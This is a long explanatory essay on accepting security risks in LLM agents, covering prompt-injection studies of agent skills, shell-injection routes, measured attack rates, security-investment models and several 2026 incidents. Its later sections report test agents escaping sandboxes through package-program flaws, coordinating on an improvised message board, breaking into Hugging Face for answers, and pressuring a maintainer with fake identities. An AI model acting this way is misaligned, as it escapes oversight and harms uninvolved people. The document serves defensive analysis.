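*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference between having a flaw and being open to attack through it. The study examined all 48,682 skills on the ClawHub marketplace as of March 2026, looking for flaws that honest authors had introduced by accident. It assumed an attacker who could only plant text in something the agent would read, such as an email or web page.

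The researchers could identify the exact library versions in 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6%) included a version with a known flaw. They checked by hand whether input from the agent could reach the flawed function, and it could in only 47 of the 1,555 (3.0%). Many skills listed a library that they never loaded, or used it only during development. Fifteen of the 47 were at risk only if the user's computer had a certain file of saved passwords.

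Flaws in the skill developers' own code were far more dangerous. Skills often insert text from the agent directly into a command, and the researchers confirmed that the agent's input could reach such a weak point in 315 skills. They also ran some of the flagged skills in a sandbox and tested them with harmless attacks.

| Where the flaw was | Cases tested | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| In a library | 14 | 0 |
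| In the skill author's own code | 22 | 21 |

The difference is clear, but Li and colleagues caution that 14 cases are too few to give a precise rate. One of the 14 flaws could be reached from another computer over the network, though not through the agent's input, so it was "unreachable" only for the attacker they considered.

The sandbox test gave each skill its input directly. In a second test, an agent built on the older model GPT-4o-mini had to read the planted text and decide how to run the skill. The attack succeeded with 97 of 200 flagged skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, however, the agent's own shell ran the attacker's command before the skill started.

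This happened because of how a shell reads a line of text. Suppose a travel skill needs the name of a city, and an attacker writes a command in the destination field, wrapped in symbols that make a shell run it. The agent copies the field into the line that starts the skill. The shell runs the attacker's command before starting the skill, so the attack works even if the skill is well written. Of the 97 skills involved, 56 had no exploitable flaw of the kind the researchers were looking for. A reviewer could have correctly approved the code of those 56 skills, and the attack would still have worked.

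The researchers repeated the 97 successful attacks using the shell, and 92 worked again. When they left the skills unchanged but replaced the shell with a tool that passed the text to the skill without interpreting it, only ten worked, all through flaws in the skills themselves.

The ten successes are 5% of the 200 skills, but this figure is a minimum. In another 18 skills, the attack reached the weak point but failed because a library was missing, so some of these attacks might have succeeded with a complete installation. The agent sometimes blocked an attack by tidying up the text, such as by rewriting a strange city name. An explicit instruction to copy the text unchanged overcame this in 21 skills. A developer should not call a flaw unreachable just because one model cleaned up the input.

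The results come from a single marketplace, and success rates would differ with a model other than GPT-4o-mini. But any agent that puts unchecked text into a shell command can open the same route through the shell, whichever model it uses.

The email assistant's designer can claim that a particular action is unreachable, such as deleting mail when the assistant has no permission to do so, but cannot claim this about prompt injection.

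### Evidence for a claim that a flaw is unreachable

Barsch and colleagues regard proof that a flaw cannot be exploited as unattainable, and look instead for specific evidence, such as a repaired version or a condition that the program never meets. A reviewer should be able to check each piece without repeating the whole analysis. For the flaw in the email assistant's image library, the record could contain:

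| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| What the analyst examined | The versions of the assistant and the library, and the settings in use |
| The attacker considered | Someone who can send the user email or control a web page, but has no access to the computer |
| The reason | "Vulnerable code not in execute path", with the lines of code that support it |
| Every way in | Message text, attachments, web pages and any saved drafts that the inbox tool returns |
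| Calls that the analysis could have missed | The table of attachment types, which a person has checked for image entries |
| A test on the running system | An email with a malformed test image never reaches the decoder |
| Proof that the test can detect the flaw | The same image triggers the flaw when a tester gives it directly to the decoder |
| An independent check | A second reviewer has compared each statement with the logs and code |
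| Changes that cancel the claim | A new tool that opens attachments, a new entry in the table or a different version of the library |

The direct test on the decoder matters because an attack can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a damaged test file or a missing library. If the designer cannot yet supply this evidence, the accurate VEX status is "under investigation".

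## How much insecurity is worth accepting

Even well-documented evidence that a flaw is unreachable can be wrong, so the email assistant's designer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Lampson's formula multiplies the chance of a breach by the cost of dealing with it. For a known weakness, it helps to split the chance of a breach in two:

expected loss = chance of reaching the weakness × chance of exploiting it × damage

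Suppose a malicious image has a 20% chance each year of reaching the assistant's flawed image library and a 50% chance of working if it does. If a successful attack would cost $30,000, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $3,000 a year. If the designer finds no route to the library but allows a 1% chance that an attacker will find one the analysis missed, the expected loss falls to $150 a year. A repair that would take a programmer a full day can then wait for the next routine update.

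Because the loss is the product of the three numbers, halving any of them halves the loss, and the designer can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. Keeping untrusted text away from the model makes the weakness harder to reach, and training the model to ignore planted instructions makes it harder to exploit. Removing the agent's ability to send email limits the damage.

### The best amount to spend

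In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, professors at the University of Maryland's business school, published a model of how much an organisation should spend on reducing this loss. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, restate it. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with the protection already in place, *L* the loss from a breach, and *z* the extra spending. One of Gordon and Loeb's two formulas for the effect of spending is, in its simplest form:

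chance of a breach after spending z = v ÷ (az + 1)

The number *a* measures how well the money works. If *a* is 0.0001, the first $10,000 halves the chance of a breach, and the next $10,000 only brings it down to a third of the original. The organisation wants to minimise the sum of what it spends and what it still expects to lose:

total cost = vL ÷ (az + 1) + z

Spending more is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar. One extra dollar reduces the expected loss by avL ÷ (az + 1)², so the best spend is the point where this equals 1:

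avL ÷ (az + 1)² = 1

az + 1 = √(avL)

best z = (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a

The first dollar spent saves *avL* dollars. If that is less than 1, no amount of spending pays for itself.

Consider two mailboxes, each with a 10% chance of a breach (*v* = 0.1) and with *a* = 0.0001:

| | Large company's mailbox | Small shop's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss with no extra spending | $100,000 | $5,000 |
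| Saving from the first dollar | $10 | $0.50 |
| Best spend | About $21,600 | Nothing |
| Chance of a breach afterwards | 3.2% | 10% |
| Expected loss that remains | About $31,600 | $5,000 |

Even the company should accept a good deal of risk. Cutting its chance of a breach to 1% would cost $90,000 and leave an expected loss of $10,000. The total of $100,000 equals its expected loss if it did nothing.

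How much the shop should spend depends on the price of protection. If halving the chance of a breach cost $2,000 instead of $10,000, the best amount would rise from zero to about $1,160.

It can make sense to spend less on protecting a more vulnerable system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, gives the example of a manufacturer that divides its spending among databases in steps of $1 million. A database worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, while one of the same value with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The guide assumes that spending reduces risk faster in more vulnerable databases, so a fourth million for the second database would save less than it costs.

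### The 37% limit and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for both of their formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. The company in the table should spend 21.6% of its expected loss.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proved the limit for any formula in which more spending never increases the chance of a breach and each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance by at most the same percentage as the dollar before it. The proof also assumes that the organisation is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average loss.

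The reasoning is short. Let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best spend *z*. One more dollar would save exactly one dollar there, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar cut the loss by at least that fraction, so the original loss *vL* was at least *R* × e^(z/R). It follows that:

z ÷ vL ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R) ≤ 1/e

The last step holds because *x* × e^(−x) is never greater than 1/e, whatever the value of *x*.

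Lelarge's conditions are plausible when an organisation can choose among many independent protections and buys the most cost-effective ones first. They can fail when a protection works only once it is complete. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases in which enough spending removes the risk entirely. In these cases, the optimal spending approached 50% of the expected loss, or 100% with a slightly looser requirement on the formula's smoothness.

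Many deterministic limits on agents are all-or-nothing in this way. Suppose that removing the "send email" tool would cost the company $50,000 in staff time and eliminate the $100,000 expected loss, while removing only half of the tool would achieve nothing. The company should remove the tool, even though doing so costs 50% of the expected loss, because the best spend in the table would leave it with a higher total cost of about $53,200.

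The assumption of risk neutrality can fail too. A risk-neutral owner is indifferent between a certain loss of $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $100,000. An owner who would go bankrupt from the larger loss can reasonably spend more on security than the amount the model gives.

Gordon and Loeb's other formula, v^(az + 1), is relevant to prompt injection because it describes weaknesses that are hard to reduce when *v* is close to 1. Lelarge shows that, under this formula, the best amount to spend on reducing the weakness is zero for very vulnerable systems as well as for very safe ones. An owner facing such a weakness should spend the money on limiting the damage instead.

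Willemson warns that neither formula is guaranteed to describe a real system. A designer can use the model to see why some risks are not worth treating, but can use it to set a budget only if someone has measured how much each protection helps.

### Weak passwords on unimportant accounts

A similar calculation led Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014) to contradict years of standard guidance. *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* argued that people should use weak passwords, and reuse them, on accounts where they have little to lose. People can put only limited effort into passwords, and any effort that goes into protecting a worthless account is unavailable for the bank account. Using a hundred random eight-character passwords would mean memorising 800 characters and remembering which password belongs to which site. When the researchers counted this effort alongside the expected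 loss, a rule against all weak or reused passwords was no longer the best policy.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a user has 20 forum accounts, each worth $1 to them, and each forum has a 2% chance of leaking its passwords in a year.

- With 20 separate passwords, the expected loss is 20 × 2% × $1 = $0.40 a year.
- With one shared password, a leak at any forum exposes all 20 accounts. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, so the expected loss is about $6.65.

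Reusing a password is worthwhile only if the user keeps valuable accounts out of the group that shares it. Without such accounts, sharing costs the user about $6 a year and saves them from memorising 19 passwords. If they also use the password for an email account worth $10,000, the expected loss rises by more than $3,300.

*Understanding Password Choices* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2016) found that people tend to memorise a strong password on a site where they type it often, and then reuse it on other sites. A leak at an unimportant site can then expose one of the passwords they most need to protect.

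Dulkin (2014), in *Weak Password Advice From Microsoft*, objected that users can't reliably tell which accounts are unimportant. Someone may care little about a social media account, but an attacker can collect personal details from it or use it to send convincing messages to the owner's colleagues. Employees also reuse personal passwords at work, so a password choice that seemed harmless at home can harm their employers. Dulkin worked for CyberArk, which sells protection for passwords and other credentials, but the objections don't depend on its products.

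Dulkin also objects that people need not memorise their passwords. A password manager, a program that generates and stores them, makes a unique password almost as easy to use as a shared one. If the user in the example has a password manager, separate forum passwords save $6 a year for almost no effort, so there is little reason to reuse passwords.

A user who counts only their own losses can also overlook harm to others. In 2023 an attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on the genetic-testing service 23andMe. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the attacker got into about 14,601 accounts and exposed the data of around 10 million people, partly through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives. Some of those people may have had strong, unique passwords.

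### Measured rates of prompt injection

The designer of an email assistant needs to estimate how likely a planted instruction is to work. Published figures range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences and found that attackers who could adapt succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Newer agents did much better in 2026. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 720 attack attempts, ten for each of 72 scenarios. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

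| Agent | Automated check | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | On | 0% for each model |
| The latest Claude models | Off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | On | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol with the check on, 5.83% is 42 of 720 attempts. Very few attacks on the Claude models succeeded even without the check, which suggests that most of their protection came from their own resistance.

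The comparison has several limits. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, but the attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so no tested model faced an attacker adapting to it. The agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

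Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any check could catch a harmful program when installing it looks like a normal part of setting up a project. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related attack on Claude Code with Opus 5, which worked about 80% of the time with the automated check on. Ordinary-looking steps caused the attacker's code to run, without the model obeying a planted instruction as it would in a standard prompt injection. A very low success rate for one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the rates for others.

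The public challenge to Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant is closer to the invented one. About 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails, and none obtained the secret.

### What zero successes prove

An attack that never worked in a test can still have some chance of working. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask which value of *p* would make this outcome only 5% likely:

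(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n attempts would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. This figure is only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

The limit depends on what counts as an independent attempt. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so repeating one attack ten times provides less information than trying ten different attacks.

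| Test with no successes | What counts as one attempt | n | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Claude model with the automated check | Every run | 720 | 0.42% |
| Each Claude model with the automated check | Every scenario | 72 | About 4% |
| Emails to Irarrázaval's assistant | Every email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
| Emails to Irarrázaval's assistant | Every person | 2,000 | 0.15% |

For the Claude models, the right figure is between 0.42% and 4%, depending on how similar the ten runs were. GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 successes also call for caution, because they could have come from as few as five scenarios.

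Even the correct limit covers only attacks like those in the test. If an attacker invents a method that none of the 72 scenarios included, its chance of success could be higher than 3/n. The limit for Irarrázaval's assistant also applies only to an assistant with the same strict instructions about email.

### Many attempts at a small chance

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts works is:

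1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.42% | 4% | 34% | 99% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Almost certain |

A designer can combine such a figure with the damage each tool allows. Suppose the email assistant receives 1,000 independent hostile messages a year, each with a 0.1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 63%. If the assistant can send mail, a breach might cost $50,000, so the expected loss from the first breach is about $31,600. If it can only save drafts, and a misleading draft wastes $20 of the user's time, the expected loss is about $13.

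Checks also take time. Confirming three outgoing messages a day, at 30 seconds each, takes the user about nine hours a year, worth roughly $460 at $50 an hour. This is worthwhile even if the user catches only half of the bad messages. Confirming 20 drafts a day would take 61 hours a year, worth about $3,000, to prevent a loss of $13. The designer should therefore require confirmation for sending and accept the risk from drafts.

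Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same failed email 1,000 times may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Successes can also cluster, because text that fools one copy of a model will often fool the others. A provider with 1,000 customers might then have no losses for years and suddenly have hundreds. The average loss could be the same as if the breaches were spread evenly, but hundreds at once would be much harder for the provider to survive.

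Callegaro and colleagues adapt the Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that arrive in bursts, where each attack temporarily makes another more likely. In their model, an organisation does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing a budget in advance. News of a working attack on the LLM an agent uses is a reason for the agent's owner to reconsider an accepted risk immediately.

### Who accepts the risk and who bears the loss

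The Gordon-Loeb model originally included only an organisation's own losses. *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds the losses of other people and organisations, and shows that the best amount to spend for society depends on the total. Suppose a breach of the large company's mailbox would cost the company $50,000 and its customers $950,000. With the earlier figures, the company would do best for itself by spending nothing, although the total loss of $1 million justifies spending about $21,600. Its managers could follow the rules for risk acceptance exactly and still leave their customers badly protected.

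Such a loss can spread from one document to others, as a flaw in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI writing assistant, shows. In July 2026 Willison described the flaw, which the researcher Håkon Måløy had discovered. If a user drafts a document from a source that contains hidden instructions, Copilot may follow them, change the draft and copy the instructions into it. A colleague who later uses that draft as a source can spread the instructions further without seeing the original. Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft privately, but 144 days later no fix covered every form of the attack.

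The first user chose to give Copilot an outside document, but the colleague received a file from someone they trusted and made no decision about the risk. According to Lelarge's analysis of computer viruses, people tend to protect themselves too little in such cases because part of the benefit goes to everyone they might otherwise infect, and they get nothing in return.

Regulators can move some of the loss back to the organisation that could have prevented it. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined 23andMe £2.31 million after an attacker gained access to the personal information of 155,592 people in the UK, which comes to about £15 per person (ICO, *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data*, 2025). A company that expects such a fine has to include it in its own losses, which raises the amount worth spending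 on security. But the fine came almost two years after the attack, and it did not make the exposed data private again.

Refusing every risk can create other risks. Clinton argues that a security chief's job is to make the risk from agents "legible and bounded", because an organisation that waits for zero risk will wait forever. Employees whose requests are always refused may connect agents to company systems without permission, leaving the security team with no record of what those agents do and usually no way to turn them off. Clinton recommends starting with a small group of users, watching the results and then expanding access. Only people with the authority to accept the remaining risk should do so.

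Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when companies accept this argument. The argument is still sound for risks that stay inside the company, since a ban does not protect the company if employees ignore it. It is weaker when outsiders would bear the loss, because an executive's authority to accept risks for the company does not extend to risks for its customers.

The user of an email assistant can accept the risk of a misleading draft, which wastes only their own time. But the inbox contains other people's medical news, addresses and private complaints, and a leak would harm people who never agreed to let an AI read their messages. The designer should include these people's losses in the damage estimate, even if the user is willing to take the risk.

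## When an accepted weakness becomes reachable

A decision to accept a risk depends on facts about the system, which can change after someone has signed the record. For example, the email assistant's designer may accept misleading drafts because the assistant cannot send mail. If a colleague later adds a sending tool, that reason no longer holds, but the signed record doesn't show the change. A break-in at Microsoft, an agent at Anthropic and several AI tests in 2026 show how such assumptions fail.

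### An old test account at Microsoft

Microsoft (2024) reported that on 12 January 2024 it detected an attack on its corporate systems by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reported that the attackers had reached the email accounts of some of Microsoft's senior leaders. They had entered through an old account in a test environment that ran no live service.

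The account had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The attackers tried a few likely passwords on a limited number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid detection, until one worked.

Leaving such an account with only a password seems tolerable if it leads only to test data. This one led much further, through a series of permissions that Microsoft traced:

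1. From the test account, the attackers found and took over an old test application. It had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use data without knowing the owner's password.
2. They created more applications of their own, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
3. They used the old test application to give their own applications a permission that allows access to mailboxes.
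4. Their applications then logged in to Microsoft's email service and targeted corporate accounts.

Microsoft's report does not explain why a test application had access to the corporate environment, or whether anyone had decided to leave the test account without a second factor. The missing second factor may have been an oversight rather than an accepted risk. Either way, anyone who judged the test account by the data in its own environment would have badly underestimated the possible damage. If the test data was worth $1,000 and the corporate mail $10 million, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of 10,000 as soon as someone gave the application its access, even if no attacker had noticed yet.

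Microsoft says its current policy would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the test environment today. It also concluded that attackers with a state's resources had changed how it needs to balance security and business risk. It advises customers to check the permissions of every user and application, especially unknown or unused ones, and to give an application access only to the mailboxes it needs.

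The advice about permissions matters more to a designer. A second factor would probably have stopped this password attack, but an attacker who got into the test application some other way would still have had a route to corporate mail. If the application had lacked access to the corporate environment, the weak account would have mattered little. The email assistant's designer could create the same problem by connecting a test copy of the assistant to a real mailbox and forgetting to disconnect it.

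### A new model with the same permissions

An assumption can fail even when nobody changes a permission, as happened with Anthropic's incident-response agent. Its reviewers had accepted that it could write anything in Slack because they expected its messages to be reports for people. After the team replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the agent used Slack to ask a second agent for a code fix.

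Clinton and colleagues later read the model's recorded reasoning. The model had noted that its assigned work was finished, then considered fixing the problem itself. The older model, Claude Opus 4, had never done this.

The limits held because none of them depended on what the model was likely to try. The first agent could read production logs but could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The second agent could write and upload code, but a person had to review it before it reached production. The agents communicated in a channel that engineers could see. Clinton's revised worst case was that the uploaded code might contain a line from the production logs.

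The agent's original review covered only some of this protection, because the human check on new code was part of the second agent's setup. If the second agent had been allowed to change the live system directly, the same Slack message could have led to a change that no one had reviewed.

Anthropic allowed the new behaviour. Requests between agents, which people monitor, are now a regular part of its incident response. Reviewing a decision can therefore also lead to knowingly accepting a slightly larger risk. Clinton recommends designing controls for the models that will exist in six months. Elaborate prompts make poor controls because teams tend to remove them once a better model can do the job without them.

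### Internet access in British cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately accepted a larger risk. In its cyber tests, an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the most a model could do, AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in these tests at the time.

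According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempting one challenge in July 2026 took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. These actions occurred in 10 of 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

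| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also seen no clear need to tell trained models to leave real people alone. A record without incidents would have been weak evidence for either view. By the 3/*n* rule, the true incident rate could be up to about 7% despite the 44 attempts without incident, even if each attempt was independent and the five models behaved alike. Those attempts are also not evidence of how a more capable model would behave.

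Some test prompts contributed to the unsanctioned actions by wrongly leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also took such actions in some attempts where they had the right instructions, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented all of them.

Some of AISI's protections did work. The sandbox separated the tests from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. The security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the tests within about an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because the team relied on general monitoring and did not monitor the tests in real time.

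Outside AISI, the project's maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public, suspicious of some code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance. People who had no part in the decision to allow internet access were therefore among the last defences against the consequences of that decision.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that by 1 October AISI was ready to resume most testing, after tightening its controls on internet access, adding monitoring during the tests and changing how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. In a later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave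 as expected.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

In an account of its July 2026 incident, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI had not given its agents direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a program on its internal network. That program had limited internet access so that it could download the packages.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox. To measure the agents' full hacking ability, it ran them without the safeguards of its public products. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning also did not cover these tests, so safety depended heavily on the sandbox. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package program, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

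The assumption of isolation had failed weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage of the package program, and staff opened a security incident |
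| 8 July | OpenAI had rebuilt the program, but agents regained internet access |
| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Their team blocked a known route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and let the tests resume. This fixed the flaws the team had found, but the decision to run the tests depended on the broader claim that agents could not reach the internet or one another. Agents were inside another company's systems three days after the rebuild.

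OpenAI also seems to have underestimated how long the agents would keep trying. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, 93% were among these 198. A test designer who expects agents to give up on impossible tasks may therefore accept a weak barrier on the tasks where agents try hardest to get past it.

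OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so they may be less effective against a different one. In a separate test after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Leaving safeguards off had therefore made the agents much harder to contain in the sandbox.

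OpenAI now aims to ensure that an attacker or agent that compromises one service cannot reach the internet through that service alone. It continuously tests its barriers with simulated attacks. It also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during testing or reinforcement learning. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had also ended internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards as layers of one defence.

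A configuration mistake can also break isolation. Anthropic found four incidents in which testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One outside partner had built all the tests involved. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million test records that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

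A tester can catch this mistake by having the sandbox try to contact an outside address before each test, and not starting the test if the attempt succeeds. This check would not have caught the flaws in OpenAI's package program, which let agents out only after they had found an unexpected way to use it. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government's November 2026 guidance, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends tight permissions, credentials that expire quickly and a tested way to shut everything down.

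### Old flaws that become cheap to exploit

People also accept weaknesses because exploiting them seems to take more skill or time than an attacker would devote to it. AI is undermining this reason. Clinton writes that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw appears and when a working attack exists, and expects models to find vast numbers of bugs that have gone unnoticed in code, sometimes for years. Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 have already found serious flaws in the OpenBSD operating system, the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser that years of human review had missed.

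For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worthwhile if:

chance of success × gain > cost of the attack

Suppose exploiting the flaw in the email assistant's image library takes two weeks of expert work, worth $10,000, and access to a small shop's mailbox is worth $2,000 to the attacker. The attacker would lose money even if the attack were certain to succeed. If an AI model can do the work for $200, the attack is profitable on average whenever its chance of success is above 10%. The chance that someone will attempt it may then rise from almost zero to almost 100%, even though the library, the assistant and the mailbox haven't changed.

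An attacker who can reuse an attack also spends less per victim. If the $10,000 of expert work opens 1,000 mailboxes, each one costs $10. So even before AI could do the work, the high effort an attack required was a poor reason to accept a reachable flaw in widely used software. It was also a poor reason to ignore attackers like Midnight Blizzard, who want intelligence and do not need to make a profit.

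AI can also make it practical to search for combinations of flaws. Ten accepted flaws can form 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered chains of three, and 20 flaws can form 6,840. Most of these chains would achieve nothing, and a human attacker would try only the most promising, but software can try many more. A reviewer who judged each flaw harmless on its own, as is usual in a VEX statement, would not have considered the chains. The agents in OpenAI's incident combined several flaws in real systems.

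The change can be fast. dig.watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises to find hidden data, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. These are exercises, so the figures do not show that the cost of real attacks fell by the same proportion. But a company that reviewed its accepted risks in late August and then waited three months could have relied on an outdated estimate of attackers' abilities for most of that time. Clinton argues that organisations cannot govern agents by reviewing a list of risks once a quarter.

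Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and OpenAI is building tools for this purpose. But repairs help only if owners install them, and an accepted flaw is one the owner has decided not to repair yet. Easier repairs should therefore also prompt a review of accepted flaws. If an AI model can fix the image library in ten minutes, the designer no longer has much reason to tolerate the flaw.

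Decisions to accept a weakness because it would do little damage are less affected when attacks become easier. A misleading draft that wastes $20 of the user's time still wastes $20 if the attack takes no effort to prepare, although a flood of such drafts would raise the total. Decisions to accept a weakness because the system lacks the permission to do harm also remain sound, provided the software enforcing that permission has no exploitable flaw. OpenAI's experience is a reason not to rely on one such program to prevent a severe loss.

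### Events that should reopen a decision

Any event that could make a weakness easier to reach, easier to exploit or more damaging should reopen the decision to accept it.

| Event | What it can increase | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New connection | Chance of reaching the weakness | The assistant starts reading a calendar to which strangers can send invitations |
| New permission | Damage | Credentials that could only read mail can now send it |
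| New model | Chance of success, and damage if the model finds new uses for its tools | The provider replaces the model behind the assistant |
| New data | Damage, and chance of reaching the weakness if outsiders wrote the data | A clinic starts emailing the user's test results |
| Cheaper attacks | Chance that someone tries and succeeds | Someone publishes a working attack on the image library |

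New data is easy to overlook because the agent and its permissions stay the same. Anthropic's reviewers accepted the incident-response agent partly because the production logs contained no personal information and, in their judgement, no text from outsiders. If a developer later started recording customers' messages in those logs, neither reason would hold.

A sign that an assumption has already failed should also reopen the decision. OpenAI's staff had such a sign in late May, but the people who later decided to resume the tests did not hear about it. Anyone who sees such a sign therefore needs to know which decisions depended on the assumption and who made them.

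OpenAI set itself a rule that closely matches these events. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must update its framework if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk, and must review it at least every 12 months. Regular reviews are useful because some changes happen outside the organisation, as when a domain on Salesforce's allowlist expired. A yearly review may be reasonable for checking who owns a domain, but a decision that depends on what attackers can't yet do needs review far more often.

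Software can detect many of these events. The email assistant's designer can store the approved tools, permissions, data sources and model version with each accepted risk, and have a program compare them with the live system before every update. If they differ, the update waits until the person who accepted the risk has reviewed it. The designer also has to ask the provider for a model version that won't change, because otherwise the provider could change the model when the designer hasn't updated the assistant. This comparison can't detect that an attack has become easier, so someone also has to follow reports of newly exploited flaws, such as CISA's catalogue.

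If every change reopened every decision, reviewers would soon approve them without reading, as people do with frequent permission prompts. Each record should therefore list the facts its decision depends on. For example, a designer can accept misleading drafts as long as the user reads them and nothing sends them automatically. A new model gives little reason to reconsider that decision, because the designer has already assumed that the model may obey planted text. But if the designer lets the assistant delete newsletters without confirmation because the current model rarely mistakes other mail for a newsletter, replacing the model removes the evidence for that decision.

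The designer also has to decide what happens during a review. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The email assistant can follow a similar rule with little disruption. If a review is unfinished, ordinary software can switch off sending and deleting while the assistant continues to save drafts.
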